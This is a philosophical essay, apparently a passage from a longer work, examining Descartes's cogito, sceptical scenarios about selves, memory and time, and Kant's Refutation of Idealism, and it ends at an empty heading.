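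Descartes treats these seemings as no less certain than his own existence. But "I seem to see a light" claims more than "I exist" or "I am thinking". I have to be thinking for the demon to deceive me about anything, but I do not have to seem to see a light. He could deceive someone who had been blind from birth. Thinking that I seem to see a light also does not make it true. The thought and the visual experience are separate events, so if I cannot be wrong about the experience, there must be some further reason.

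Descartes's answer to Gassendi makes it easy to miss that the certainty of my existence doesn't show I have described my experience correctly. If I seem to be walking, I exist. But I would also exist if I had misjudged what I seemed to be doing, because a mistaken thought is still a thought.

The word "seem" is also ambiguous. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who says "It seems to me that the Democrats are headed for defeat" is giving a cautious opinion, which implies nothing about his experience. But someone who looks at a visual illusion and says that one line seems longer, while knowing that the lines are equal, is describing his experience. Descartes is also describing his experience when he says he seems to see a light. It might be hard to say "I'm inclined to think there is a light" sincerely and be wrong, but whether Descartes could be wrong about his experience is a separate question.

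Descartes also says it is obvious that the same "I" doubts, understands, wills, imagines and senses, and that nothing could make this clearer. This too goes beyond "I exist", since he is claiming that several mental activities have a single owner.

### "It thinks"

Descartes admits that he does not yet know what this "I" is. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, thought Descartes should not have used the word so freely. We know only that our sensations, representations and thoughts exist, he wrote: "It thinks, we should say, just as we say, it lightnings." When we say that it is raining, we do not suppose that something does the raining. Bertrand Russell later agreed that Descartes was entitled only to "there are thoughts".

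Most philosophers who cite this remark take Lichtenberg to mean that there may be thoughts that nobody thinks. *Finding Oneself in the World* (Doerksen 2023) shows that he probably meant something milder. Lichtenberg begins the note by observing that some of our representations seem to depend on us and others do not, and he asks where the boundary is. He seems to have doubted whether we produce our thoughts, since many of them simply come to us. He did not deny that somebody has them, and he ended the note by saying that we need to assume the "I" for practical purposes. The more radical doubt is still worth considering, even if Lichtenberg did not hold it.

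In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported that when he looked for what he called himself, he always came upon some particular perception, of heat or cold, light or shade, love or hatred, pain or pleasure. He never caught himself without a perception, and never observed anything except the perception. He concluded that people are nothing but bundles of perceptions.

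Hume may have looked for the self in the wrong place. If a self is whatever *has* the perceptions, we have no reason to expect to find it among them, just as a photographer doesn't expect to find the camera in the picture. Newman describes another reply, that a pain comes with a point of view. Someone in pain is aware of the pain as *his*, and he can notice this without knowing what kind of thing he is.

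Philosophers who look inward disagree about whether they find any such "mineness". Merlo, in *A defence of Lichtenberg*, describes this as a stalemate, because each side relies on its own impression of what experience is like and has little independent evidence. He therefore tries to settle the matter without relying on either impression, and so does Thorpe.

### A demon who destroys every self

Thorpe adapts the sceptical argument about hands. In his new scenario, the demon destroys the external world and then all selves as well, including me and himself. By "selves" Thorpe means only whatever people refer to when they say "I". Before doing this, the demon makes sure that all thought will carry on exactly as it would have done. Experiences of rain and the belief that it is raining still occur, as they did in his first scenario, but now nobody has them. The argument runs:

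1. If I know that I exist, I know that this scenario is false.
2. I do not know that this scenario is false.
3. So I do not know that I exist.

The first premise follows from closure, as it did in the argument about hands. If this argument succeeds, I also lose all other knowledge that I can see requires my existence, including my knowledge that I am thinking, that I am in pain, and that I am having a yellow visual experience.

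Someone who rejects closure can reject this argument too, as can someone who thinks we know there is no demon because we could not easily have been wrong about it. Thorpe can accept this because he wants to refute the common view that some knowledge of ourselves is immune to the doubts that affect our knowledge of the world. If the same reply works in both cases, the two kinds of knowledge are equally secure.

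To support the second premise, he asks what reason I have to think the scenario is false. If my evidence is that there is a yellow experience, it does not rule the scenario out, because the scenario includes one too. Thorpe thinks Hume showed that we should describe our evidence in this impersonal way. I could insist that my evidence is that *I* am having a yellow experience, which would rule the scenario out, but then I would be assuming what is in dispute.

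We might still know by reason that thoughts need a thinker. A thought may seem to be, by definition, a state of somebody's mind, which would make thoughts without a thinker as impossible as husbands without spouses. Thorpe replies by introducing the term "thoughts*" for things that have the content or felt character of thoughts but are not states of any self. He then redescribes the scenario as one in which there are thoughts* but no selves, and the definition of "thought" cannot show that thoughts* don't exist.

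A critic may say that thoughts* are as obviously impossible as a square triangle. Thorpe replies that some philosophers, including Lichtenberg, have believed in them, and that on the prevailing interpretation Buddhists do too. He thinks anyone who calls them obviously impossible has to explain how so many intelligent people could be as confused as someone who believes in square triangles. If Doerksen is right, Lichtenberg should not be counted among these philosophers, but the Buddhists are enough for Thorpe's argument.

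This shows that the impossibility is not obvious, but it does not show that thoughts* are possible. Intelligent people tried for centuries to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, before this was proved impossible in 1882. Thorpe can reply that he only needs to claim that I do not *know* the scenario is false, and that I won't know this until someone similarly proves that thoughts* are impossible.

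### What the sceptic assumes about selves

The scenario is impossible if a self is just a bundle of thoughts, as Hume believed, because the demon cannot destroy the bundle and keep all the thoughts. Thorpe answers with a second version, in which the demon leaves behind only a churning mess where thoughts occur at random. For one moment, by chance, the mess contains exactly the thoughts I would have been having.

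Bundle theorists do not count just any collection of thoughts as a self. Most require the thoughts to cause one another in the right way, and the thoughts in the mess do not. Others require the thoughts to fit together psychologically, but my thoughts fit together largely because of their history, and the thoughts in the mess have no history. So on most versions of the theory, no self exists at that moment, yet my experience would still be as it is now, including my apparent memories. Thorpe admits that one version would rule this scenario out, because it counts even a momentary chance cluster of thoughts as a self. He calls it a niche view and is not sure anyone holds it.

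One might also object that I am my brain and my thoughts depend on it, so the demon cannot destroy me and keep my thoughts. Thorpe replies that we know about brains from science, which relies on the experience that the sceptic has already called into question. Besides, the same objection would rule out the more familiar demon, who destroys my body and leaves me thinking, and few philosophers dismiss that demon for this reason.

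Merlo raises the opposite possibility, that there are too many thinkers. He imagines a community of "poliselfists", who believe that each human brain supports several selves and that these selves produce every thought together. When a poliselfist notices thinking, she will say "we are thinking" but not "I am thinking", because she believes no single self is doing it. Merlo argues that she understands the words "I" and "think", and that we cannot show she is wrong by reflecting on what they mean. We ourselves say that a union or a jury believes something even when not every member agrees.

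If he is right, "I am thinking" is not true every time it is thought, since a group could think it, and then "I" would refer to nobody. Descartes also can't argue that if we exist, then I exist. If three judges jointly announced "We find the defendant guilty, but I disagree", nobody could tell who disagreed, because no single judge made the announcement. I find it harder to imagine several selves sharing one toothache than several judges sharing an opinion, though Merlo points out that some scientists and philosophers take group consciousness seriously. Poliselfists still believe that somebody is doing the thinking, so their doubt is less radical than Thorpe's.

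### What "I" refers to

Someone might still object that "I exist" cannot be false, since, as the English philosopher Bernard Williams observed, anyone who believes that he exists is right. Thorpe agrees with Williams, but says that I cannot use this point against the demon without assuming that someone has the belief, which is what the sceptic has asked me to show.

A defender can appeal instead to a rule, which many philosophers accept, that "I" always refers to the thinker of the thought in which it occurs. If that is right, any thought containing "I" has a thinker. Thorpe says the rule looked plausible because we took for granted that thoughts have thinkers. A more cautious rule is that "I" refers to the thinker of the thought, *if there is one*.

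Suppose, though, that the stronger rule is part of what "I" means. Then no thought containing "I" can occur in the demon's scenario, but something that resembles one still might. Thorpe compares this with seeing a bottle and thinking "this bottle is blue". Some philosophers hold that I can have this thought only if there really is a bottle in front of me. They do not conclude that I can prove there is a bottle by examining my thoughts, because if I were hallucinating, I could not tell that way that I had failed to have the thought. Similarly, I may not be able to tell whether I am having an "I" thought or something that only resembles one.

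I could also object that nobody can sensibly conclude "I do not know that I exist". Thorpe grants that this may be so, but he compares his argument to the liar paradox. The sentence "this sentence is false" leads to a contradiction that nobody can believe, but the paradox remains until someone finds the mistake in the reasoning. Thorpe thinks his argument is in the same position, and I think he is right about that.

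### The case for a thinker

Williams thought Lichtenberg's "there is thinking" leaves something out. Suppose the thought that it is raining occurs, and so does the thought that it is Tuesday. It does not follow that anyone has the thought that it is raining *and* it is Tuesday, because the first thought may be mine and the second yours. To describe the situation fully, we have to say which thoughts occur together, and the natural way to do this is to say who has them. Williams allowed that there might be a way to do it without mentioning thinkers. Doerksen adds that Lichtenberg's defenders do not have to describe a world of thoughts without thinkers, since they claim only that Descartes has not ruled one out. Williams does show that "there is thinking" is incomplete as a description, but something other than a self, such as a chain of causes, might complete it.

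The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke argues more directly that what makes a state conscious is that there is something it is like *for the subject* to be in it. So there cannot be conscious states without subjects, such as a headache that nobody feels. If he is right, thoughts* may be possible, but they are not experiences, so the demon's scenario contains no experience. I seem to have excellent evidence that I am not in such a scenario.

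Doerksen replies for the sceptic that Peacocke may be right about what conscious states are, but that this doesn't entitle me to assume any are occurring now. She thinks I can take for granted only that *something* is present. Thorpe similarly suggests that there may be only the appearance of a thought. This position is consistent, but Thorpe's scenario seemed possible because all thought and experience carried on as before and only their owner was missing. If the sceptic now has to doubt that there is any experience, I find the scenario much harder to take seriously.

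I think Thorpe's argument is weakest where he dismisses the momentary self. He considers someone who redefines "I" as whatever thinking is happening at that moment, even in the churning mess. He replies that this only makes a new sentence certain, and that it is not what we mean when we say "I am in pain". He is right about ordinary speech. When I tell the dentist that I am in pain, I mean the person who made the appointment. But Descartes has given up the ordinary meaning. He sets aside everything about himself that he can doubt, says he does not know what the "I" is, and claims that it exists only while it is thinking. If "I" refers to whatever has this thought, whether a soul, a brain or a cluster of thoughts that lasts for a second, Thorpe has not shown that the demon can destroy it and leave the thought.

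Lichtenberg's defenders may answer that if the "I" might be no more than the thought itself, "I exist" means little more than "there is thinking". That seems true to me, and on this reading Descartes and Lichtenberg hardly disagree. But then Descartes cannot yet say that the "I" who is certain of existing is the same one who sat down by the fire and decided to doubt everything.

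## Time and memory

Descartes is certain that he exists for as long as he thinks. In a passage that Newman quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes allows that if he stopped thinking altogether, he might stop existing. So he can't yet be certain that he will exist tomorrow. He can't be certain about his past either, because early in the Second Meditation he supposes that nothing he remembers ever happened.

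In the Third Meditation, Descartes adds that a lifetime divides into countless parts, each independent of the others. The fact that he existed a moment ago does not imply that he exists now, unless some cause keeps him in existence, and he thinks this takes as much power as creating him. He finds no such power in himself, and uses this as a step in a proof that God exists. But the same premise limits what he can know before he finishes the proof, because if the parts of a life are independent, his present thought could occur exactly as it does without any of the earlier thoughts he seems to remember.

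My memories can still be good evidence of past events, even though they could exist without those events. In the same way, a footprint is good evidence that somebody walked past, even though wind and water could have shaped the sand that way. But Descartes has set aside everything the demon could counterfeit, and that includes memories.

Descartes also says that since it is true now that he exists, no deceiver could ever make it true that he had never existed. This seems right. Tomorrow it will still be true that I existed today. But by then my only evidence will be my memory, which the demon can tamper with, so I will no longer be certain of it.

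A present thought can last for some time. Descartes discussed this in 1648 with his visitor Frans Burman, whose notes survive as *Conversation with Burman* (2012 translation). Burman assumed that every thought is instantaneous. Descartes said this was false, because everything he does takes time and he can continue the same thought for a while. Even "I am, I exist" takes about a second to think, and anyone who reaches the end must have kept the beginning in mind.

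### Remembering a proof

Descartes wants to rebuild the sciences, which depend on long chains of reasoning. His usual example is the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. One proof uses a line through the top corner parallel to the base. The angles on either side of that corner equal the two angles at the base, and together with the top angle they make a straight line, which is two right angles. I cannot help believing the theorem while I follow the proof, but next week I may remember only that I once proved it.

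The demon can mislead me about a proof I remember in two ways. He can give me the memory of a proof I never went through, or he can give me a mind that finds bad proofs convincing and leave my memory accurate. He can also interfere before I finish a long proof. By the twentieth step I am relying on my memory of most of the earlier ones, and he could alter what I remember of the fourth.

Descartes's remedy is the rule that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. He calls a perception clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also sharply separated from everything else. An intense pain is very clear but often not distinct, because people confuse it with an obscure judgement about something they suppose is in the painful spot.

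Descartes defends the rule by appealing to God. In the Third Meditation he argues, from premises he perceives clearly and distinctly, that a perfect God exists and would not deceive us. In the Fourth he argues that we cannot withhold assent from what we perceive in this way, so if such a perception were false, we could not avoid the mistake and God would be to blame for it.

Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian who wrote the fourth set of objections to the *Meditations*, thought Descartes's argument was circular. Descartes seems to need God to trust clear and distinct perception, and to need clear and distinct perception to know that God exists. *What is the Cartesian Circle?* (D'Amato, 2012) quotes Descartes's reply that we are certain God exists while we are considering the reasons that prove it. Afterwards, he says, remembering that we perceived something clearly is enough for us to be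 certain of it, provided we know that God exists and does not deceive us.

Many readers have taken this to mean that God guarantees our memory. If so, Descartes avoids the circle, because he does not need a guarantee for a proof while he is attending to it. But D'Amato points out that I will soon stop attending to the proof of God as well, and will then only remember having proved that he exists. I cannot use God to vouch for that memory without relying on it. So it seems I would have to keep the proof of God in mind for as long as I wanted to know anything else.

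Descartes does not seem to have believed that God guarantees the reliability of memory. Burman suggested to him that, even after proving that God is no deceiver, he might think he remembered something that he did not. Descartes replied that he could say nothing about memory, that everyone should test his own, and that people with doubts should use written notes. Notes help with ordinary forgetfulness, but they are of no use against the demon, who could have forged them. In the Fifth Meditation, too, Descartes says he can come to doubt the theorem about triangles while still remembering that he perceived it very clearly, so he is doubting the truth of what he perceived rather than his memory of perceiving it.

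Several commentators therefore think that God guarantees the truth of what I once perceived clearly, not the accuracy of my memory of perceiving it. The proof of God still poses a problem for this reading. Newman compares the meditator to Sisyphus, whose boulder rolls back down whenever he gets it near the top. Each time the meditator turns away from the proof, he can wonder again whether he was made to go wrong about what seems most evident, including the proof itself.

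Burman complained that Descartes's proof was long and that each thought would push out the one before. Descartes replied that thoughts take time and that the mind can think of more than one thing at once, since he was aware at that moment of both talking and eating. He concluded that we can grasp the whole proof together. His example gives this conclusion only limited support, because he also admits that the mind cannot think of *many* things at once, and his proof has several axioms.

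Newman and Nelson propose that after enough practice, the meditator needs no proof of God's existence because he finds it as evident as the fact that two is even. When he tries to doubt it, he has to think about God, and thinking about God shows him that God exists, just as trying to doubt his own existence shows him that he exists. This would keep doubt from returning, but only for someone who finds God's existence self-evident, and many people have studied Descartes's arguments without coming to find it so.

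According to D'Amato, Bernard Williams thought Descartes wanted a rule of accepting whatever one has at any time perceived clearly and distinctly. Someone following this rule doesn't have to keep the proof of God constantly in mind. Williams considered this structure sound, but objected that the proofs of God are invalid and fail to convince even someone who is attending to them.

If Williams is right about the proofs, Descartes is never certain of more than he can hold in mind at one time. This affects the *cogito* too. Newman observes that Descartes lists his own existence, along with two and three making five, among the things he cannot doubt while he attends to them. On Newman's reading, he can doubt both afterwards. Other commentators hold that the *cogito* is permanently safe, but they can only mean the present-tense thought. "Yesterday I proved that I existed" is about the past, and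 the demon can make it false.

### A world five minutes old

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell raised a doubt about memory that doesn't require a demon. He supposed that the world came into being five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with a population that "remembered" an unreal past. There would be fossils of animals that had never lived. He argued that remembering happens in the present and that events at different times are logically independent, so a memory could be just as it is even if the remembered event had never happened. He did not intend the hypothesis to be taken seriously, and called it "logically tenable, but uninteresting".

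As with the demon, my evidence cannot change the odds, because I would expect the memories and fossils I have now whether the world is old or new. But Huemer's reply to the demon also applies here, since very few worlds that began from nothing should contain diaries that agree with their owners' memories. This is a reason to think the world is old, but it does not give the certainty Descartes wanted.

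In *Scepticism and Animal Faith* (1923), the Spanish-American philosopher George Santayana argued that sceptics usually stop too soon. Some doubt the external world because only their own experience is present to them. But their past and future are not present to them either, so he concluded that a consistent sceptic of this kind ends in a *solipsism of the present moment* and can be sure of nothing beyond what is before him now. Santayana did not think anybody could live by this. He held that people trust their memories out of what he called animal faith, not because of an argument.

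A solipsist of the present moment also has trouble giving an argument. Reasoning takes time, and anyone who reaches a conclusion has to trust that he went through the premises. Five minutes is long enough for a short argument, but a single moment is hardly long enough for any. The sceptic can reply that this is a problem for all of us, since we accepted the premises. Thorpe gave the same reply when people told him that nobody could believe his conclusion.

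Santayana's solipsist still has his present experience, and Russell's five minutes leave everyone time to notice a headache.

### Half a microsecond

In 2022 the philosopher Alexander Pruss began with the plausible claim that every perception, including introspection, takes time. There is then a gap between being in pain and being aware of it. Pruss supposes that this gap is one microsecond, a millionth of a second, and that the universe came into existence, fully formed, half a microsecond ago, so it is younger than the gap. The table traces one brief pain and shows what replaces it in this young world.

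| Time | Ordinary world | Half-microsecond world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A brief pain occurs and ends | Nothing exists |
| 0.5 microseconds | The brain is processing the pain | The world begins, with a brain in exactly this state |
| 1 microsecond | Awareness of having been in pain | The same awareness, though the pain never occurred |
| About a second later | "Something hurt" | "Something hurt" |

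The report is true in the ordinary world but false in the young world, where the judgement behind it is also false, even though the speaker is sincere and has paid attention. Pruss calls the hypothesis crazy, but no crazier than Descartes's demon.

The sceptic's argument requires the pain to be over before the world begins. A real toothache lasts for hours, so a world created complete in the middle of one would contain the toothache. Even a twinge lasts longer than half a microsecond, since nerve cells work in thousandths of a second. But the sceptic can change the numbers. If a twinge lasted a tenth of a second and I became aware of it after half a second, the argument would still work for a world that began a quarter of a second ago.

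Descartes said that the *cogito* could start from any kind of thinking, so "I am in pain, therefore I exist" should work. Pruss thinks that, given the delay, I am entitled at most to "I was in pain, therefore I existed", and I am not entitled even to that if the world may have only just begun. Some philosophers hold that the past is as real as the present. On their view, if I existed a moment ago, I exist in a sense that does not depend on what time it is. But I would then be relying on a theory of time that is disputed and so open to doubt.

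One could object that I must at least exist in order to *think* that I was in pain. Pruss replies that I become aware of this thinking only after a further delay. His reply succeeds against someone who infers their existence from a premise found by introspection, but not against a self-verifying thought. The thought "I exist" is true while I am thinking it, whether or not I have noticed it yet. The young-world scenario therefore casts more doubt on "I am in pain" than on "I am thinking".

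McGinn, in *Skepticism and Self-Knowledge*, draws a milder conclusion from the same kind of delay. He holds that a man who has stubbed his toe cannot be wrong that what he feels is pain, or that he is the one who feels it, but can be wrong about when he feels it. McGinn imagines a brain that stretches across billions of miles, with sensations of pain in one region and beliefs about pain in another. Signals take so long to cross it that its owner may judge "I am in pain now" two centuries after the pain stopped. Signals in our own brains also need time to get from the areas that process pain to the areas that form judgements, though we are usually still in pain when the judgement forms. But a scientist could wire someone up so that all his judgements about his own mind came five minutes late.

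McGinn remains certain that there has been pain in his life, but someone in Pruss's world is wrong about this. McGinn thinks we cannot mistake the *kind* of sensation because we feel it directly and apply the right concept to it. This reason also looks weaker once there is a delay, because if the sensation ended two centuries ago, nobody is feeling it when the judgement forms. Only a signal arrives, and a signal that can arrive late might also arrive garbled, or arrive when there was no pain to cause it. McGinn compares the case to light from a distant galaxy that may no longer exist, but dust can redden such light on the way, so it can be distorted as well as delayed.

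### Can experience and awareness coincide?

In 1689 the French bishop Pierre-Daniel Huet objected to the *cogito* on the grounds that time passes while Descartes is reasoning. First Things' *Dogmatic Descartes* describes the objection, following an account by the historian Thomas Lennon. Huet took the *cogito* to be an inference, and argued that by the time Descartes concludes that he exists, the thinking he relies on is already past. Descartes can therefore say only "I am thinking, so I will exist" or "I was thinking, so I exist". Neither follows, because on Descartes's own principle he can be sure he exists only while he is thinking. Huet's objection assumes only that each moment is independent of the next, which Descartes himself had asserted.

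Burman had asked Descartes much the same thing four decades earlier. He said that being aware of a thought is itself a thought, which must come a little later, so I can be aware only that I *was* thinking something a moment ago. Descartes agreed that there are two thoughts, but denied that the earlier one has to be over. He said the mind can think of more than one thing at a time and can keep a thought going while reflecting on it.

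With most toothaches, the ache probably goes on while I judge that I have it, and the judgement is true. This is a good answer to Huet, who assumed that the thinking must have stopped by then. But Descartes shows only that the two thoughts *can* overlap. To be certain that they did in a particular case, I would have to know that the ache lasted until I made the judgement, and any way of checking this would itself take time.

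Some of Descartes's followers went further and said that a thought and the awareness of it are the same thing. Descartes had encouraged this view by defining thought, in a passage Hennig quotes, as everything that is in us in such a way that we are immediately conscious of it. As Huet reports the view, someone who thinks that it is day also knows that thought, and this knowledge is the thought itself. There would then be no time between the thought and the awareness of it in which a world could begin.

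Huet thought this was absurd, since the thought of day and the day itself are obviously different. They are, but the day is outside the thinker. His opponents deny that awareness is related to a thought the way a thought is related to daylight, so the comparison assumes what Huet has to prove.

Pruss has a better argument. Suppose that whenever I am in a conscious state, I am instantly aware of it. This awareness is also a conscious state, so I must be aware of it too, and so on without end. Pruss introspects and finds no such series. But the series starts only if each awareness is an additional state. If the awareness is part of the original state, or identical with it, there is only one state.

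Pruss considers a version of this, on which awareness of a pain is partly made up of the pain. If that is right, nobody in the half-microsecond world could be aware of a pain that never happened. But he thinks the theory is open to doubt, so it cannot support a claim to certainty, and he finds it implausible for more complicated cases. For example, someone might think he was aware of being aware of being aware of a pain when he was only aware of being aware of it.

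Even if the theory is true, it applies only to the awareness that comes with having a pain, and an introspective judgement requires more than that. The man absorbed in a quarrel has a toothache without judging that he has one, and Pruss suspects that many animals are in pain without being aware of it. To judge that the ache is sharp, or worse than it was this morning, I have to compare it with other things and apply concepts to it. That takes time even if feeling the ache does not, and telling the dentist takes longer still. So even if there is no delay between a pain and the feeling of it, the delay that McGinn and Pruss rely on may remain between the pain and what I believe or say about it.

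### Does anyone experience a lasting self?

These hypotheses are disturbing partly because people assume that they continue to exist from one moment to the next. The British philosopher Galen Strawson doubts that a sense of self requires this assumption. In the London Review of Books in 1996, he wrote that people ordinarily think of the self as a single mental thing that has experiences and a personality and is distinct from everything else. He argued that a person can have a vivid sense of being a single mental thing without any sense that it has a personality or that it lasts.

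Strawson relies largely on his own case. In January he was anxious about a lecture he had to give in March. The anxiety was certainly his, but he had no sense that the mental self he was aware of in January would be the one giving the lecture. When he thinks about himself as a subject of experience, he feels "continually new". He knows he is a human being with a long history, but he finds this remote from how he experiences himself.

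Strawson also rejects the American psychologist William James's description of consciousness as a stream. When Strawson is alone and thinking, his consciousness seems to him to keep stopping and restarting, and he puts unbroken stretches at a few seconds at most. He suggests that the sense of flow comes from the things we are conscious of. Someone who works in a room for an hour sees the same rain and holds the same pen, and may mistake the continuity of these things for continuity in his own consciousness.

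Perhaps Strawson breaks up his experience by examining it. He accepts that this is possible, and that nobody can settle the question, since we would have to observe our experience while it was unobserved. But he replies that even when we haven't set out to watch our thoughts, we sometimes realise that they *have been* broken up.

That reply depends on memory. To notice that his consciousness has restarted, Strawson has to remember that it was going on before. But he could have the same impression if the world had begun this instant with him in it. So his experience cannot show whether the self lasts, just as Hume's failure to find a self could not show that there wasn't one. It does count against the claim that we all simply feel ourselves continuing. Strawson accepts that other people are quite unlike him in this respect, and that some experience their lives as a continuous story.

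On the continuity assumption, he gives up the idea that we must feel there is a single lasting subject. But he still assumes that he has had a series of experiences and knows roughly what order they came in. The half-microsecond world casts doubt on that too.

Some philosophers think that introspection requires a lasting subject. In *Missing the Subject* (2025), a paper on language models, Zakharova argues that introspecting takes time, so there must be someone who has the mental states throughout. She holds that current models lack the psychological continuity this requires, but acknowledges the objection that a subject existing only for a moment might still introspect.

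For people, at least, the required continuity may be short, because the same subject has to last only from the ache to the judgement. If one person had a toothache and another replaced him before the judgement formed, the second person's judgement "I was in pain" would be false, however exact his impression of the ache. But one of Strawson's stretches of a few seconds would be long enough, so a person could be right about his toothache even if he was wrong about who he was that morning.

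## Replies to the demon that assume a continuous inner life

Most philosophers who have tried to answer the demon rely on a much longer stretch of inner life than it takes to notice a toothache. The sceptic seems to have granted that a person has experiences over time and knows about them, and these philosophers try to show from this that there is a world outside that person.

The continuity assumption has three parts, which a sceptic can doubt separately. Suppose I remember a toothache and a visit to the dentist. I assume that there was *a series* of experiences, and that I didn't come into existence a moment ago with these memories. I assume that the experiences had *one subject*, the person who now remembers them. And I assume that I can know *their order*, such as that the toothache came before the visit.

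A demon could keep all my memories accurate except for when things happened. I would probably still reason that my toothache came before my visit to the dentist, because people with toothache go to the dentist. But that reasoning relies on what I know about dentists, which the demon has already given me reason to doubt.

Immanuel Kant described how a series of mental states could keep its order without belonging to a single subject. In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he imagined a row of elastic balls, each passing its whole motion to the next. If minds passed on their states in this way, together with the consciousness of them, the last mind would remember everything that had happened to the others as its own past, but it would not have been the same person all along.

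### Dreams and the thread of memory

At the end of the Sixth Meditation, Descartes calls his doubts of the last few days laughable, especially the doubt about dreaming. He now notices that memory connects waking experiences, but never dreams, to the rest of life. If a man suddenly appeared and vanished, so that Descartes could not see where he had come from or gone to, Descartes would reasonably take him for a ghost or a figment of his own brain. But when he sees where things come from, where they are and when they reach him, and can connect them without a break to the rest of his life, he is certain that he is awake.

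In the third set of objections to the *Meditations*, Thomas Hobbes asked whether someone could dream that his dream fitted with a long series of past events. If so, the dreamer would pass Descartes's test for being awake. Descartes replied that a dreamer cannot really connect his dream with the past, though he may dream that he does, and that he will easily recognise his mistake when he wakes.

Descartes is right that connecting two things differs from dreaming that one has connected them, but the person applying the test has to know which he is doing. A security thread is a good sign that a banknote is genuine, but not if the forger can make you believe you have seen the thread. A dreamer would discover his mistake when he woke, but the demon could keep his victim from ever waking.

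Hobbes also asked whether an atheist could tell from his memories that he was awake. Descartes replied that the atheist can infer that he is awake but, without God, cannot be certain of it. He had said much the same about the atheist's geometry. By the Sixth Meditation, Descartes thinks he has proved that God exists. His trust in the test rests on that proof, so he does not offer the test as an independent answer to the demon.

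The test relies on all three parts of the continuity assumption, because it compares the present with a single life whose events I can put in order. If the sceptic does not grant them, I have only a present impression that everything fits together. That impression is still some evidence against an ordinary dream, since dreams are often disjointed. It is very weak evidence against the demon, because he could produce the impression directly.

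### Kant's Refutation of Idealism

Kant thought it a scandal that philosophers had to accept the existence of things outside us merely on faith. In the second edition of the *Critique* (1787), he added a short proof, the "Refutation of Idealism", against what he called the problematic idealism of Descartes. An idealist of this kind is certain of his own existence but thinks nobody can prove that anything in space exists. Kim (2024) explains in *The Meaning of 'Refutation' in Kant's Refutation of Idealism* that Kant meant to use the idealist's own position against him by showing that the inner experience he does not doubt depends on outer experience.

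Chignell (2010), in *Causal Refutations of Idealism*, quotes the whole proof, which is only a paragraph long. It runs roughly as follows:

1. I am conscious of my existence as determined in time. That is, I know that my experiences came in a certain order, for instance that I felt pleasure before I felt this pain.
2. To know this, I must perceive something that lasts while my experiences change.
3. This lasting thing cannot be something in me. All I find in me are representations (Kant's word for perceptions, thoughts and the like), and they come and go, so I would need something else that lasts to date them by.
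4. So what I perceive must be an actual thing outside me, and not merely my representation of one.
5. So I can know the order of my own experiences only because there are actual things outside me that I perceive.

Kant was still working on the third step as the book went to press. The reason given for that step comes from a correction he put in the new preface, apparently because he could no longer change the proof itself. He added that the proof does not show that every perception is accurate. In dreams and delusions we seem to perceive things that are not there, but he thought we could do this only because we had perceived real things before.

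The second step is plausible for things we see. As Kant says, we notice that the sun has moved by comparing it with objects on the earth that stay put. It is less obvious why the lasting thing has to be outside me. Vogel (1993), in *The Problem of Self-Knowledge in Kant's "Refutation of Idealism"*, points out that I might be the lasting thing. If I can know directly that I have persisted while my experiences changed, I don't need anything else to date them, so the idealist can accept the first two steps without believing in an external world.

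The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* fills this gap with Hume's claim that we never find a lasting self when we look inwards. Vogel replies that our impressions of outer objects are just as intermittent, because you see a house from one side, turn away, and see it again from another. If intermittent impressions could not reveal a lasting thing, we could not know of any lasting thing. The second step would then imply that we never know the order of our experiences, although Kant started by assuming that we do.

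In a note to the proof, Kant gives his own reason, which is that the "I" in "I think" is only a thought and contains nothing we perceive that could serve as the lasting thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009), he held that I grasp the identity of this "I" only indirectly, from the way my experiences fit together. If that is right, I can hardly use this identity to find out how they fit together in time. Chignell accepts that the bare "I" cannot be the lasting thing. But he cites many passages in which Kant says that we are also aware, through inner sense, of an *empirical* self, to which our changing states belong, and he sees no good reason why this self could not be the lasting thing.

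### Dating one's own past

In *Kant and the Claims of Knowledge* (1987), Paul Guyer drew on Kant's later notes to build a stronger version of the argument. McDonough's *Defending the Refutation of Idealism* (2000) presents this version in three stages.

Guyer begins with our knowledge of events in general. Memories do not come with dates on them. The order in which I remember events does not show the order in which they happened, because I can remember my fiftieth birthday and then my fifth. I also cannot go back and look at the events themselves.

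I therefore need rules that limit the possible orders of events. If I have one mental picture of someone lighting a fuse and another of an explosion, I cannot tell from the pictures alone which event came first. I can work it out if I know that lighting fuses causes explosions.

Guyer then applies this to my own experiences. If I remember a headache and a departmental meeting, I cannot tell from those memories alone whether the headache came before, during or after the meeting. I have to connect my experiences with things that follow known laws. In Vogel's illustration, I watch the sun set and remember seeing it overhead. I know I had these experiences at different times because the sun caused both and cannot be in two places at once.

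McDonough turns this into a formal argument. If I have a justified belief about the order of my experiences, it must rest on evidence, because the only alternative is to tell the order from the experiences themselves, which I cannot do. The evidence must include laws, and since these laws are not psychological, they are about the external world. Evidence can justify a belief only if I am justified in accepting the evidence. So if I have any justified beliefs about the order of my experiences, I also have justified beliefs about the external world.

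Brueckner (1991), in *The Anti-Skeptical Epistemology of the Refutation of Idealism*, accepted that Guyer had recovered what Kant finally intended, but drew the "depressing conclusion" that the argument offers "no solace to opponents of skepticism". One reason to think so is that the sceptic can agree that I know the order of my experiences only if I know about the external world, and then argue that since I do not know about the external world, I do not know the order of my experiences.

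McDonough replies that the Refutation only has to show that nobody can consistently claim rich knowledge of their own mental life while denying all knowledge of the world. It does not have to prove that we know anything. In response, some people may become more thorough sceptics and others may reconsider the reasons for scepticism.

McDonough also defends the premise he thinks weakest, that the laws I rely on are not psychological. Guyer had argued, following an early work by Kant, that there could be no psychological laws of the right kind. McDonough thinks this is too hard to show, and appeals instead to the sceptic's own standards. The sceptic counts something as evidence only if I have access to it, since otherwise the mere possibility of a demon would not threaten my beliefs. But nobody has access to psychological laws that would put their experiences in order the way Newton's laws do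 for the positions of the planets.

But this standard seems to rule out physical laws as well. I am no more directly aware of the law of gravity than I am of a law about headaches. A sceptic who insists on the standard therefore has to give up his knowledge of the order of his experiences, whichever kind of law it depends on. McDonough can accept this, because it still makes the sceptic's mixed position untenable, but it brings the sceptic no closer to admitting that there is a world.

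### Could I date my experiences from the inside?

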